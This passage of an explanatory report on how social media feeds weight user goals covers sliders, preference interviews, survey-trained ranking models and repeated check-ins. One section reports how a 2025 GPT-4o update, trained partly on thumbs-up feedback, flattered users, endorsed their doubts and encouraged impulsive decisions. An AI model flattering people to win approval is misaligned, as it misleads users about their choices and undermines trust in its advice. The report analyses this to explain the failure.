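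Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source recommender software for Bluesky and related apps. It would let people choose a prosocial feed or design their own. It could show whether people keep using a prosocial feed without being paid, although those who choose one are unlikely to be the people whose feeds have the most angry posts.

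## Letting users set the weights

Letting people design their own feeds, as GreenEarth plans to do, requires turning their wishes into weights. Importance ratings can't determine these weights, because they don't show how much of one goal a user would give up for a given amount of another. A user who rates wellbeing at 9 out of 10 and entertainment at 6 might still refuse to lose ten good jokes to avoid one gloomy post.

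### Asking about amounts

Suppose a feed shows a user 30 posts in a session and can predict the chance that each one will make her laugh, teach her something useful or leave her feeling worse (a crude stand-in for wellbeing). Swing weighting starts from the worst and best levels of each outcome that the feed could realistically deliver. The user imagines a session with all three at their worst and picks the one she would most like to move to its best level. That change, or swing, gets 100 points, and she scores the other two relative to it.

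| Posts per session that… | Worst | Best | Points for the swing | Points per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave her feeling worse | 8 | 3 | 100 | 20 |
| make her laugh | 2 | 12 | 60 | 6 |
| teach her something useful | 1 | 5 | 40 | 10 |

Dividing the points by the number of posts in the swing gives weights that a value model can use:

Score = 6 × P(laugh) + 10 × P(useful) − 20 × P(feels worse)

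She gave 60 points to a swing of ten funny posts and 40 points to a swing of four useful ones. A useful post therefore has the higher weight, at 10 points compared with 6 for a funny post.

A trade-off question is another way to estimate the same weights. One session has 2 funny posts and 3 that leave her feeling worse. Another has 12 funny posts and is otherwise the same. How many posts that leave her feeling worse could the second session contain before she liked the two equally? According to her points, ten extra funny posts are worth 60, enough to offset three more bad posts, so she should answer 6. If she says 5, ten funny posts offset only two more bad posts, and the weight on feeling worse should be 30 instead of 20. Neither answer is the true one, but the gap between them gives some idea of how unsure she is. The system could show her both sessions and ask again.

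The range in the question also affects the weight. If the question had offered a fall from 8 bad posts to 7, she should have given it 20 points. Someone who reacts to the words "feeling worse" and skims over the numbers might still give it 100, which would make the weight five times too high. Wording can have a similar effect. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe often got different answers when they asked whether a post makes "you" angry and whether it would make "people" angry. Order might matter too, because she scores later swings by comparing them with the first. A platform can test for this by asking random groups the questions in different orders and comparing the average weights.

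### Learning weights from choices between feeds

Instead of assigning points, the user could say which of two feeds she prefers. Let r be the number of laughs that one bad post cancels out.

| Feed A | Feed B | Her choice | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 funny, 6 bad | 6 funny, 4 bad | B | 2 bad posts outweigh 6 laughs, so r is above 3 |
| 12 funny, 5 bad | 7 funny, 4 bad | A | 5 laughs outweigh 1 bad post, so r is below 5 |

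The next pair should offer four laughs against one bad post, which would halve the remaining range.

Real people are less consistent than this, so the usual method treats each choice as partly random. If feed A's score is higher than feed B's by d, the model gives her a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−d) of choosing A. That is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1 and 88% when it leads by 2. The system then finds the weights that make her recorded choices most probable. Only the ratios between weights affect a ranking, but here their size also matters, because larger weights mean she chooses more predictably.

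Choices can only separate goals that vary separately. If the funnier feed always has more bad posts too, her choices can't show which of the two she was reacting to. One striking post might also decide the matter, and some people may favour whichever feed is on the left. (The studies below that compared lists side by side put them in random positions.)

### Sliders for 19 values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people rerank their X feeds by 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and power. The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges the values in a circle with conflicting ones on opposite sides. GPT-4o scored every post from 0 to 6 on each value, using the post's text and images, definitions of the values and two worked examples. On about 4,500 posts that several people had also rated,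 GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single rater's scores differed from the other raters' average by 1.07 points.

A post's rank depends on the sum of its scores for 19 values, each multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1. If tradition has a weight of 1 and personal security a weight of 0.25, a score of 4 for personal security adds as much as a score of 1 for tradition. A post gets a 0 for a value if it attacks that value or has nothing to do with it. A user who raises the weight for tolerance will therefore see more posts that express tolerance, but intolerant posts won't fall below neutral ones.

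In the first experiment, 141 American users filled in a 57-question survey about their values. The researchers took each person's four strongest values that also appeared in the feed and ranked posts by one of them at a time. Participants then saw the top 20 posts next to the top 20 in X's own order and said which feed contained more of that value. They were right 76% of the time overall, with 90% for caring and 62% for independence of action.

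In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and watched the feed change as they moved them. Some could move only one slider, others up to five or all 19. They later picked out their own feed 63% of the time (73% if they had changed one slider, 62% if they had changed more). Guessing alone would give 50%, so these rates overstate how often people recognised their feed. If people who couldn't tell the feeds apart guessed at random, a 63% success rate means that people recognised their feed in only about 27% of trials. The same calculation gives 52% for the first experiment.

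Neither experiment measured whether people preferred the reranked feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say a longer study is needed to find out whether users would choose it over the engagement feed. They also caution that people may not want their feeds to match their personal values. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, slider settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with survey answers. But these people had just completed the survey, and their task was to build a feed that best matched their values, so the correlation would probably have been lower if they had built a feed to enjoy.

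Interviews with 13 other people show that the weight someone gives a value can differ from how much they care about it. One cared about nature but lowered its weight because she expected people on Twitter to "amplify the worst part of it". Another raised the weight on achievement mainly to find posts about AI research, which also brought up a motivational speaker he liked.

The sliders also don't solve the problem of how much weight to give each value. Their labels defined each value but didn't show how many posts expressed it. Most posts score 0 on any given value, and pleasure and novelty are the most common values. A full weight on a rare value may change a feed less than a small weight on pleasure. Seeing the feed change helps users judge these effects, but this is hard to do with 19 sliders.

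### An interview in place of numbers

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 participants to write a short baseline description of a feed they would like on Bluesky, a social network that lets users build their own feeds. A language model, GPT-5, then interviewed about half of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and qualities such as tone. After each answer, these participants marked the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. The others got written guidance on much the same points and wrote a second description themselves.

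The system filtered and ranked up to 20,000 Bluesky posts according to each description. Participants rated the top 20 posts from both of their feeds and then compared the feeds overall.

| Source of the second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Of the interviewed people who had a preference, 62% chose the interview feed. They liked 56% of its posts and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% for their baseline feed. Written guidance made no clear difference. Both groups made their second feed after the baseline, so practice alone can't explain the interview's advantage.

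The interview also produced more strong preferences, both for and against its feed. It worked well when people had left out something essential. One person wanted news about "my community", and the interviewer asked where that was. The resulting feed covered north-east Ohio, while the baseline brought irrelevant weather alerts. But some people found that the added detail made the feed repetitive, and in other cases it ruled out so many posts that only poor ones were left. One Star Wars fan got less Star Wars from the interview than from the baseline because the other wishes diluted the main one.

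Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that the interview is weak at identifying priorities. It can show that someone wants local news and a neutral tone, but three levels of importance don't settle whether a partisan local story should rank above a neutral national one. A trade-off question about those two stories would settle it. The interview is more useful for identifying which goals belong in the score than for setting their weights.

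It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the conversation. The interviewer finished by writing a detailed marking scheme, with examples of posts that deserved high, middling and low scores. For people who worked by hand, the ranker received only their own words and some general instructions. A third group, for whom a language model expanded the short description without asking any questions, would have separated the effect of the conversation from the effect of the added detail.

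The interview may have changed what people wanted as well as recording it. Participants often copied the model's suggestions, sometimes word for word. Those who did the interview also rated posts in their baseline feed lower than the other group rated theirs, perhaps because thinking about what they wanted had made them pickier. If preferences form partly during the interview, whoever writes the suggestions has some influence over the weights.

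### What people ask for and what they pick

Studies of film recommendations have compared the weights people say they want with the films they choose. In one of them, *Looks Can Be Deceiving* (Dokoupil, Peska and Boratto, 2023), 106 people went through eight rounds, each with two lists of recommended films. One list contained the films the system ranked as most relevant to the person's taste, and the other also took account of novelty and diversity. Participants picked films they would consider watching that night, rated both lists and could then move sliders that divided a total weight of 1 among relevance, novelty and diversity.

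Users picked 37% of the films in the lists based only on relevance, but only 19% or 26% of those in the weighted lists, depending on which of two methods combined the goals. Within the weighted lists, they tended to pick the more relevant films over the more novel and diverse ones. Users who gave diversity a below-median weight rated the weighted lists higher than the other users did (2.84 versus 2.64 stars out of 5), but the others didn't respond by lowering the weight they gave diversity.

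Dokoupil and colleagues conclude that people seem to have overstated their wish for diversity, but there are other explanations. The system treated two films as different if different people had rated them, which may not be what "diverse" means to someone who wants a western and a comedy. Diversity is also a property of a list, so a person can want a varied list and still pick the safest film from it. People who had made a larger share of their early picks from the weighted lists gave higher ratings later on (2.94 stars against 2.57 after the first three rounds). They chose those films themselves, so they may just have been people who like variety, but the result is a reason not to base the weights on immediate picks alone.

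The same team then tested whether a different control would help. In *Comparing User Interfaces for Customizing Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska point out that a weight has no inherent meaning for users, unlike the price limit in an online shop. Each of their 121 participants used one of four interfaces for six rounds.

| Interface | How it sets the weights | Average weight on relevance | Average rating of the weighted list |
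|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders | User divides a total of 1 between the goals | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| Adjusted sliders | The same, but the system quietly raises the relevance weight by half, then rescales | 0.62 | 2.95 |
| More or less | User multiplies each old weight by between ½ and 2 | 0.53 | 2.85 |
| Coins | System places ten coins to start with; user can move them and adds four more each round | 0.42 | 2.57 |

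Everyone had the same goals and films, and the starting weights barely differed, but people who used coins ended up giving relevance much less weight than people who used sliders. Dokoupil and colleagues don't know why. People may tend to share out a handful of coins evenly, which would move every weight towards a third. People also found the coins easier to use than the sliders, so ease of use is a poor guide to whether an interface has captured what someone wants.

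The "more or less" buttons look like the most promising of the four. They did about as well as sliders on ratings and picks, and people understood them better. Users also request changes relative to a list they have just seen, so they don't need to know what a diversity weight of 0.25 means.

None of the four beat the relevance-only list, which averaged 3.36 stars. Personal settings did help in an earlier film study by Harper and others, which Dokoupil and colleagues describe. People adjusted how popular and how recent their recommendations were, and they rated the adjusted lists more highly. No single setting worked equally well for everyone. The adjustments may have helped partly because people can easily see how popular and how old the films in a list are.

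### Who uses the controls

The participants in these studies were paid to set their weights, but few people on large platforms bother to do so. Instagram's "Following" view replaces the whole ranking with newest-first order, and pressing "Not Interested" gives feedback about a post, but neither lets users set weights. Bluesky offers far more freedom. By September 2025, people had published tens of thousands of custom feeds there, some with tens of thousands of users.

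Most platforms at the workshop reported that only a few percent of their users, at most, used any ranking control other than following accounts. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper that reported that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of the algorithmic feed. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible buttons. These figures go up to early 2024, so they don't cover the newest controls. The participants hoped that people might one day tell an AI assistant what they want to see, but doubted that users who rarely press a button would write whole sentences.

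Low use limits how much good the controls can do directly. Suppose 3% of users set their own weights, and this improves their feeds by 10 points on a 100-point scale. The average gain across all users is 0.3 points, so a change to the default that improved everyone's feed by half a point would do more good. If prompts raised participation to 30% and the new users gained as much as the first ones, the average gain would be 3 points, six times the gain from changing the default.

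The few people who do use controls can also help everyone else. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on light negative feedback, such as pressing the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in the ranking, so most users never had to give feedback themselves. The survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3% compared with a control group, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

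Default weights taken from the keenest 3% of users may not suit the rest, so it would be better to base them on a random sample's answers to the swing and trade-off questions. Averaging those answers could hide real disagreement, though. If half the users want tradition at +1 and half want it at −1, the average is 0, which neither group wants. In that case, a platform could offer two or three ready-made feeds and ask new users to choose, which takes much less effort than setting 19 sliders. It would still need a default for people who skip the question. Judging by Meta's figures on hidden like counts, about a third of users kept whichever setting they were given.

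### When one person's feed affects someone else

Whether a user prefers jokes or bicycle repairs usually concerns only that user. But suppose 99 pupils at a school each mildly enjoy a post that mocks a classmate. Each pupil's weights govern only that pupil's feed, so the classmate can hide the post from himself but not from the others. Adding everyone's weights together would hardly help. If the 99 set their sliders for such posts to +0.1 and he sets his to −1, the lowest possible value, the total is still +8.9 in favour of showing it. The slider cannot record that he is hurt a hundred times more than any of them is amused. A rule against bullying that applies before scoring protects him however the sliders are set, though it leaves the platform to decide what counts as bullying.

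Popowski and colleagues raise a related danger of public feeds. Someone with a small account might reasonably expect few strangers to read her posts, but anyone could build a public feed that gathers posts by people like her and directs harassment at them. The researchers suggest a privacy setting that would let people browse and follow an account while keeping its posts out of the data stream that custom feeds use.

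People can also use their settings to shut out news or opposing views. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can turn a value up or down, based on the range across all users. For example, if posts that express tolerance make up 5% of the feed at the 10th percentile, nobody could go below 5%. This would keep some variety in each feed, but the minimum would depend on what other people's feeds contain, so it would be very low if most feeds had hardly any posts that express tolerance.

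Controls can affect strangers more directly when a platform uses them as evidence about a post or its author. Cunningham and colleagues describe people who report or block accounts to push down content they oppose. In response, some platforms cap the influence of these signals, and some have explored scoring how far to trust each user's reports. A cap alone limits campaign members who file hundreds of reports, but it also limits someone who files that many because a campaign is targeting her.

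## User feedback as a term in the score: YouTube, Facebook and ChatGPT

Few people answer even one question about a video, though it takes far less effort than moving 19 sliders. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those questions get a click, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. To rank by these answers, a platform has to turn them into a number for every video it might show to anyone.

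### From a few answers to a score for every video

The platform first chooses which views to ask about, ideally at random, though other conditions can affect the choice. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so that they have something to judge. It therefore gets no answers about videos that people swipe away at once. Meta's surveys in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) appear whether or not the viewer skipped the video.

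Next, engineers train a model to predict how any viewer would answer a question about any video. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray admits that predicting someone's answer to a question she is never asked "sounds ridiculous", but points out that it uses the same technology as predicting whether she will click.

The main difficulty is that survey answers are scarce. If a network learns from 10,000 records of behaviour for every survey answer, the answers will have little effect on it. Kuaishou therefore reserves a small set of parameters that it trains only on survey answers. The main ranking model uses their output, and an extra term in its training loss teaches it to rank videos that people called satisfying above ones they didn't. So the weight on surveys is set in the training loss rather than in a separate term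 of Kuaishou's final score.

TikTok keeps the survey predictions separate, as Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe in *USM*. It asks people in one survey whether they liked a video, and in another whether the video is suitable for TikTok and, if not, why. A network predicts the probability of each unfavourable answer, and each probability has its own weight in the value model.

In the example at the start of this report, the celebrity teaser beat the bicycle guide by 0.24 to 0.19. If the user has a predicted 60% chance of calling the guide worth her time and a 40% chance of saying so about the teaser, any survey weight above 0.25 puts the guide first. (The formula that discounts noisy signals would usually make this weight smaller than the quality of the question alone suggests.)

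Before setting the weight, engineers check the calibration, which compares the average prediction with how often people give that answer. TikTok's first model predicted complaints about sexual content roughly 15% too often. If every prediction were 15% too high, the effect would be the same as setting the weight 15% too high, and lowering the weight would fix it. If the model overestimates complaints for some videos and underestimates them for others, no single weight can correct both errors.

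A platform can also ignore predictions it doesn't trust. In the system that Bakhshi and colleagues describe, a video gets a fixed bonus if the predicted chance of a good answer is above 76%, a level at which about 80% of the favourable predictions were right. Below 38%, it gets a penalty that grows as the chance falls. Videos in between keep their old scores, so uncertain predictions don't reorder the feed. However, a video at 77% gets the whole bonus, while one at 75% gets none.

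### Correcting for who answers

A random sample of views doesn't produce a random sample of answers, because some people are more willing to answer than others. The resulting error is called non-response bias.

| Group | People asked | Share who answer | Answers | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 10,000 | 4% | 400 | 320 |
| Reluctant | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 50 |

Of the 500 answers, 370 (74%) are favourable. But the two groups are the same size, so if each group's answers are representative of that group, the true figure is halfway between 80% and 50%, or 65%. Inverse propensity weighting arrives at this figure by dividing each answer by the probability of getting it. Each keen person's answer counts 25 times and each reluctant person's counts 100 times, so the result is (320 × 25 + 50 × 100) / 20,000 = 65%.

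TikTok estimates those probabilities with a second model, which uses facts about the person and the video. One of the most important facts is how many surveys the person has answered before. For the quarter of users least likely to answer, when given one disliked video and one that was not disliked, the corrected model ranked them correctly 86% of the time, compared with 71% without the correction. It still underpredicted these users' complaints about sexual content by 46%, compared with 74% before the correction.

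The correction can also change the conclusion drawn from a live test. Sexual-content complaints fell by 1.4% in the raw answers, but by 3.9% after Yu and colleagues reweighted them. The tested change may have helped users who were reluctant to answer more than those who were keen to. The larger drop may also be noise, since reweighting can give a few answers a large influence on the result.

Reweighting fails when people's willingness to answer depends on the answer itself. Suppose half of the reluctant group are satisfied, as before, but satisfied people answer 1.5% of the time and dissatisfied people 0.5%, perhaps because they have already swiped on. The platform now gets 75 favourable answers from this group and 25 unfavourable ones. The group's overall response rate is still 1%, so the weights stay the same and the "corrected" figure is 77.5%, far from the true 65%. Bakhshi and colleagues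 checked that, after weighting, the people who answered closely matched those who didn't on things like age, region and activity. That check is sensible, but it can't detect whether the people who didn't answer had different opinions. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may tap an answer at random.

### YouTube's satisfaction surveys

YouTube was ranking partly by survey answers years before any of these papers. In 2021, it described a goal called "valued watchtime", meaning the time people spend on videos they consider valuable. To measure it, YouTube asked viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and asked those who gave one or two stars why. Arab News reported on another version of the survey, which asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "one of the worst" or something in between. YouTube was then surveying nearly 10% of its users and relying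 less on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because people press them for different reasons.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes how a large video platform used one network to predict both engagement (including clicks and time spent) and satisfaction (including likes and ratings). In a simpler design, all the predictions share the same lower layers, so learning to predict one thing can make the network worse at predicting another. The new design had several small sub-networks, called experts, and combined their outputs in different proportions for each prediction. A separate small network estimated how much of a video's appeal came from its position on the screen, so that this effect wouldn't be counted as part of the video's quality.

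According to KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019), the experts raised both the time people spent on recommended videos and their satisfaction in surveys, and adding more experts raised both further. Correcting for position also raised engagement. These results are good evidence that better predictions can serve two goals at once. They don't show what the satisfaction goals themselves contributed, because both versions of the network in the test predicted satisfaction.

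YouTube has published much less about how it uses surveys today. A YouTube leaflet in circulation in July 2025 still lists surveys among the ways viewers can influence their recommendations, but that doesn't show how much weight their answers get.

YouTube recognized early on that this method could promote false videos. A viewer who believes the moon landings were faked may honestly call a video about the hoax one of the best she saw all week, and YouTube would then recommend it more widely. Cristos Goodrow, who ran the recommendation team, told reporters that "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". YouTube eventually used a separate measure for such videos. According to the leaflet, changes announced in 2019 cut the time Americans spent on borderline videos that YouTube recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to by 70%.

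### Facebook's questions and the Reels interest model

Facebook got better results on misinformation with a different question. In a 15-day test in 2020, it ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to an internal document cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The test was short and covered only political posts. The question may also have favoured calmer posts, which are less often false, so the result doesn't establish that people can spot false claims when asked properly.

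In 2022 Facebook also began asking people whether they wanted to see more or fewer posts like the one on the screen. Reels, Facebook's short videos, have a similarly worded control, "Show Less." Social Media Today reports that pressing it temporarily lowers a ranking score.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) is the fullest public account of a survey-trained model in a Facebook feed. Meta asks randomly chosen viewers of Reels, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. It collects thousands of answers a day, weights them to correct for sampling and non-response, and converts each one to a yes or a no.

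A few thousand daily answers are too few to train a large network from scratch, but the main ranking model already predicts what each viewer will do. Meta therefore trained a small extra layer that estimates the chance of a good answer from those predictions and some features of the user and the video. For example, someone might watch every cycling crash video to the end without liking one or following its author. The layer can learn that people who behave like this often say the video doesn't interest them, even though watch time alone would suggest that it does.

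Meta then uses the estimate in the value formula, where a high estimate modestly boosts the video and a low one demotes it. Meta also uses the estimates during retrieval, so they affect which videos get scored.

In Meta's comparison, the new model predicted people's interests better than the old rule. Precision, the share of predicted matches that were real, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches that were found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that were right, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Together these figures imply that about 39% of the videos matched the viewer's interests.

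| Out of 1,000 videos | Old rule | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to match | 369 | 411 |
| Predicted to match, and did | 178 | 260 |
| Matched, but missed | 215 | 133 |

About 61% of videos didn't match, so a program that always answered "no match" would have been right more often than the old rule, though it would have been useless for ranking. The new model is an improvement, but more than a third of the videos it picks still don't match.

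In live tests on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.3%. Meta also reports that retention improved, without giving a figure, and that "total user engagement" rose by 5.2%. Most ranking changes achieve much smaller gains, so Meta is probably using an unusual definition of engagement, which it doesn't provide. These results may already be out of date, because Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, warns that the models and their inputs change frequently.

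### How much the answers are worth

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were using surveys of this kind. One reported the correlation mentioned earlier, about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which is nearly useless for a single choice. If predictions and answers are both normally distributed, the one of two random posts with the higher prediction will get the better answer only 56% of the time.

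But a feed picks its posts from a large pool. A post from the top tenth of predictions will beat a random post 60% of the time, and the average of 50 such posts will beat the average of 50 random ones 96% of the time. This optimistically assumes that the errors on different posts are unrelated, but a model that overestimates how much someone likes cats will be wrong about every cat video. Several platforms found that the same model worked better on some subjects than on others (cats and politics, for instance), so predictions may be decent on average but poor on the subjects that matter most.

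Companies also disagree about what makes a survey valid. Li and colleagues argue that Kuaishou's question works because people who say they are satisfied also watch and like the video more than they usually would. Bakhshi and colleagues see it as a strength of their question that the answers share little information with likes, comments and watch time. Both arguments are reasonable, since answers unrelated to behaviour may be random taps, and answers that only repeat it add nothing new. But neither comparison can show how well the answers reflect what people value. To assess that, a team needs outside evidence, such as what the same people say a week later.

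The wording also affects how useful the answers are. Workshop participants found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is too low a bar to separate good posts from excellent ones. YouTube once got around this with a scale on which four of the five options were positive: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

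Choosing a question's wording by its results is more troublesome. Platforms have done this to match their existing quality measures. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can search for an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial demotion. Also, if a team tries many questions and keeps the one that best predicts retention, that question may have come out ahead by chance. The team can guard against this by choosing the question on one set of answers and testing it on another.

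In early 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention, though several platforms said privately that at least one of their survey models was correlated with it. Some evidence now exists, all of it from the companies themselves. In Kuaishou's seven-day test, its retention measure rose by 0.04%, watch time rose by about 0.5%, and the rate of "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% in one part of the app and 1.1% in another. TikTok's survey model reduced reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.6%, and a later improvement to the network raised long-term retention by 0.01%. These gains are tiny but all in the same direction, so a survey term doesn't seem to reduce usage much, though companies are less likely to write up the surveys that failed.

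### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

Chatbot makers face a similar problem in training, though they have no feed to rank. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the choice of signals and "their relative weighting" shape how the model behaves.

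On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, which around 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

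The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

It isn't hard to see how that could happen. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan and the model could give a candid answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Two new signals, one of them based on thumbs, each score the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights, and its other changes need not have been reward signals.)

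| Weights | Candid | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| ¾ main, ¼ on either new signal | 0.725 | 0.65 |
| ½ main, ¼ on each new signal | 0.65 | 0.70 |

A team that tested each new signal separately would approve both, but flattering answers would score highest once the team combined them.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its standard evaluations of areas such as maths, coding and personality generally looked good. Safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable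 test results than to these vague doubts and released the model.

The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to improve. Facebook had a similar blind spot when it judged its 2018 feed by the points the feed was designed to maximise.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block a release over problems with the model's behaviour even when user trials look good, to give more weight to testing by hand, and to let volunteers try some versions early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would change how it uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, went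 further and called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

That seems too strong, because a thumbs-down often does mean that something went wrong, and OpenAI hasn't published a test that separates the effect of the thumbs reward from that of the other changes. But the episode does suggest that direct feedback can reward immediate appeal, just as clicks do. Surveys work well against clickbait because people are disappointed within seconds of clicking, in time for the survey. Someone who gets flattering advice about a business plan might not find out for a year that it was bad, long after she rated it. The people who rate responses are also not a random sample, so their ratings have the same selection problem as likes.

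### Asking people whether they will come back

If feedback focuses too much on the moment, a company could ask users about the future instead. Bakhshi and colleagues tested this idea on a video feed rather than a chatbot. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Meta asked viewers in 18 countries one of three questions and received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The researchers checked whether adding a viewer's single answer to a model that already used their past activity and other information helped predict whether they would return the next day.

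| Question added to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% |

Only the last question made a statistically significant difference. The second-last did not, which seems to conflict with Meta's report that using the same question in its Reels model improved retention. Both findings can be true. Knowing whether one video matched someone's interests does little to predict what she will do the next day, but a feed that matches them slightly better across hundreds of videos could still bring her back more often.

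Conversely, a question that predicts retention well isn't necessarily good for ranking. Someone who opens the app every day will say she is likely to return, no matter what she has just watched. The model accounts for past activity, but people know things about their plans that their records don't show. Some of the five-point gain may therefore come from differences between people, which don't help in choosing which video to show a particular person.

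The live test avoids this objection because it changed the ranking. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03% (95% interval 0.004% to 0.056%), reports of bad content fell by 1.4%, and "not interested" presses fell by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that next-day returns and a two-week test don't establish longer-run value for users.

Their question would not have protected ChatGPT's users either. It is about what people expect to do, and someone who wishes she spent less time on an app can truthfully answer "very likely". A person who has just heard that her business plan is brilliant would probably give the same answer. To find out whether the advice was any good, OpenAI would have to ask her again after she had tried to follow it.

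## Repeated check-ins: asking users later and correcting the weights

Asking users again later can catch what an immediate rating misses, such as advice that turned out badly or an evening of scrolling they came to regret. A check-in covers the feed as a whole by repeatedly asking users about their overall experience or state, and the company uses the answers to judge or change the ranking. But by the time a user answers, she has seen thousands of posts and may also have slept badly, argued with her sister or read the news. The feed is only one of many influences on her answer, and the weights only partly determine what the feed shows.

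### The Facebook experiment

The best-known attempt to steer a feed this way is an opt-in experiment on Facebook. Stray and Hadfield wrote in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (2023) that they and researchers from several universities had been working on it with Meta employees for two years. An experimental version of the feed ranking was to respond to participants' feedback over several months.

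The researchers planned to ask participants about good experiences on the feed, such as spending time with friends or getting useful advice, in repeated surveys over roughly three months. The questions came from a modified version of the Online Social Support Scale, an existing questionnaire. The researchers would then model how the sources and topics in people's feeds related to their answers over time. In a second round, they would use that model to choose posts that it predicted would improve later answers, much as ranking systems use predicted answers about single items.

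The second round matters more than the first because it can test cause and effect. Someone having a good month may see more of her friends' posts and also report more support from friends, without either causing the other. A model fitted to the first round can't show whether this is happening. The second round can test for it by choosing posts using the model's predictions and comparing the results with those from an ordinary feed.

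No results appear to be public more than three and a half years later, so outsiders can't tell whether the second round took place or whether it helped. In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues, including Stray, listed the use of user-level surveys to steer feeds towards long-term outcomes among the subjects with little public information. A study with a large company might never be published for many ordinary reasons, so the lack of results isn't evidence that the idea failed. But without published results, the case for check-ins rests on reasoning and related evidence.

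According to a commentary by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, platforms seldom use surveys to steer feeds directly because the answers are noisy, statistical significance is hard to reach, and the questions annoy people.

### The correction loop

A platform that wanted to correct its weights with check-ins could proceed like this:

1. Choose a question and a floor for the average answer before looking at any data.
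2. Give random groups of users slightly different weights, for example 0.9 and 1.1 on predicted benefit when the current weight is 1.0.
3. Ask a random sample of each group the question at fixed intervals, say once a month.
4. Compare the groups to estimate how the weight affects the answers.
5. Move the main weight a little in the direction that should bring the average up to the floor.
6. Keep a holdout on the original weights throughout, and ask its members the same question.

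ShareChat already does something like this with retention as the target. Here the survey answer takes retention's place.

Suppose the floor is 3.5 on a five-point scale, the latest average is 3.3, and the step size, which sets how strongly the weight reacts to a gap, is 0.5. The update is:

New weight = old weight + step size × (floor − average answer) = 1.0 + 0.5 × (3.5 − 3.3) = 1.1

If the average had been 3.6, the weight would have fallen to 0.95. (This is the Lagrange multiplier from the discussion of floors, adjusted after each survey instead of calculated once.)

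The rule adjusts the weight based only on the gap. It does not account for whether a higher weight raises users' answers, so the result depends on how the weight affects people. The table shows twelve updates under this rule in three cases.

| Effect on the average answer of adding 1 to the weight | After 6 updates | After 12 updates |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | weight 1.37, answer 3.45 | weight 1.47, answer 3.49 |
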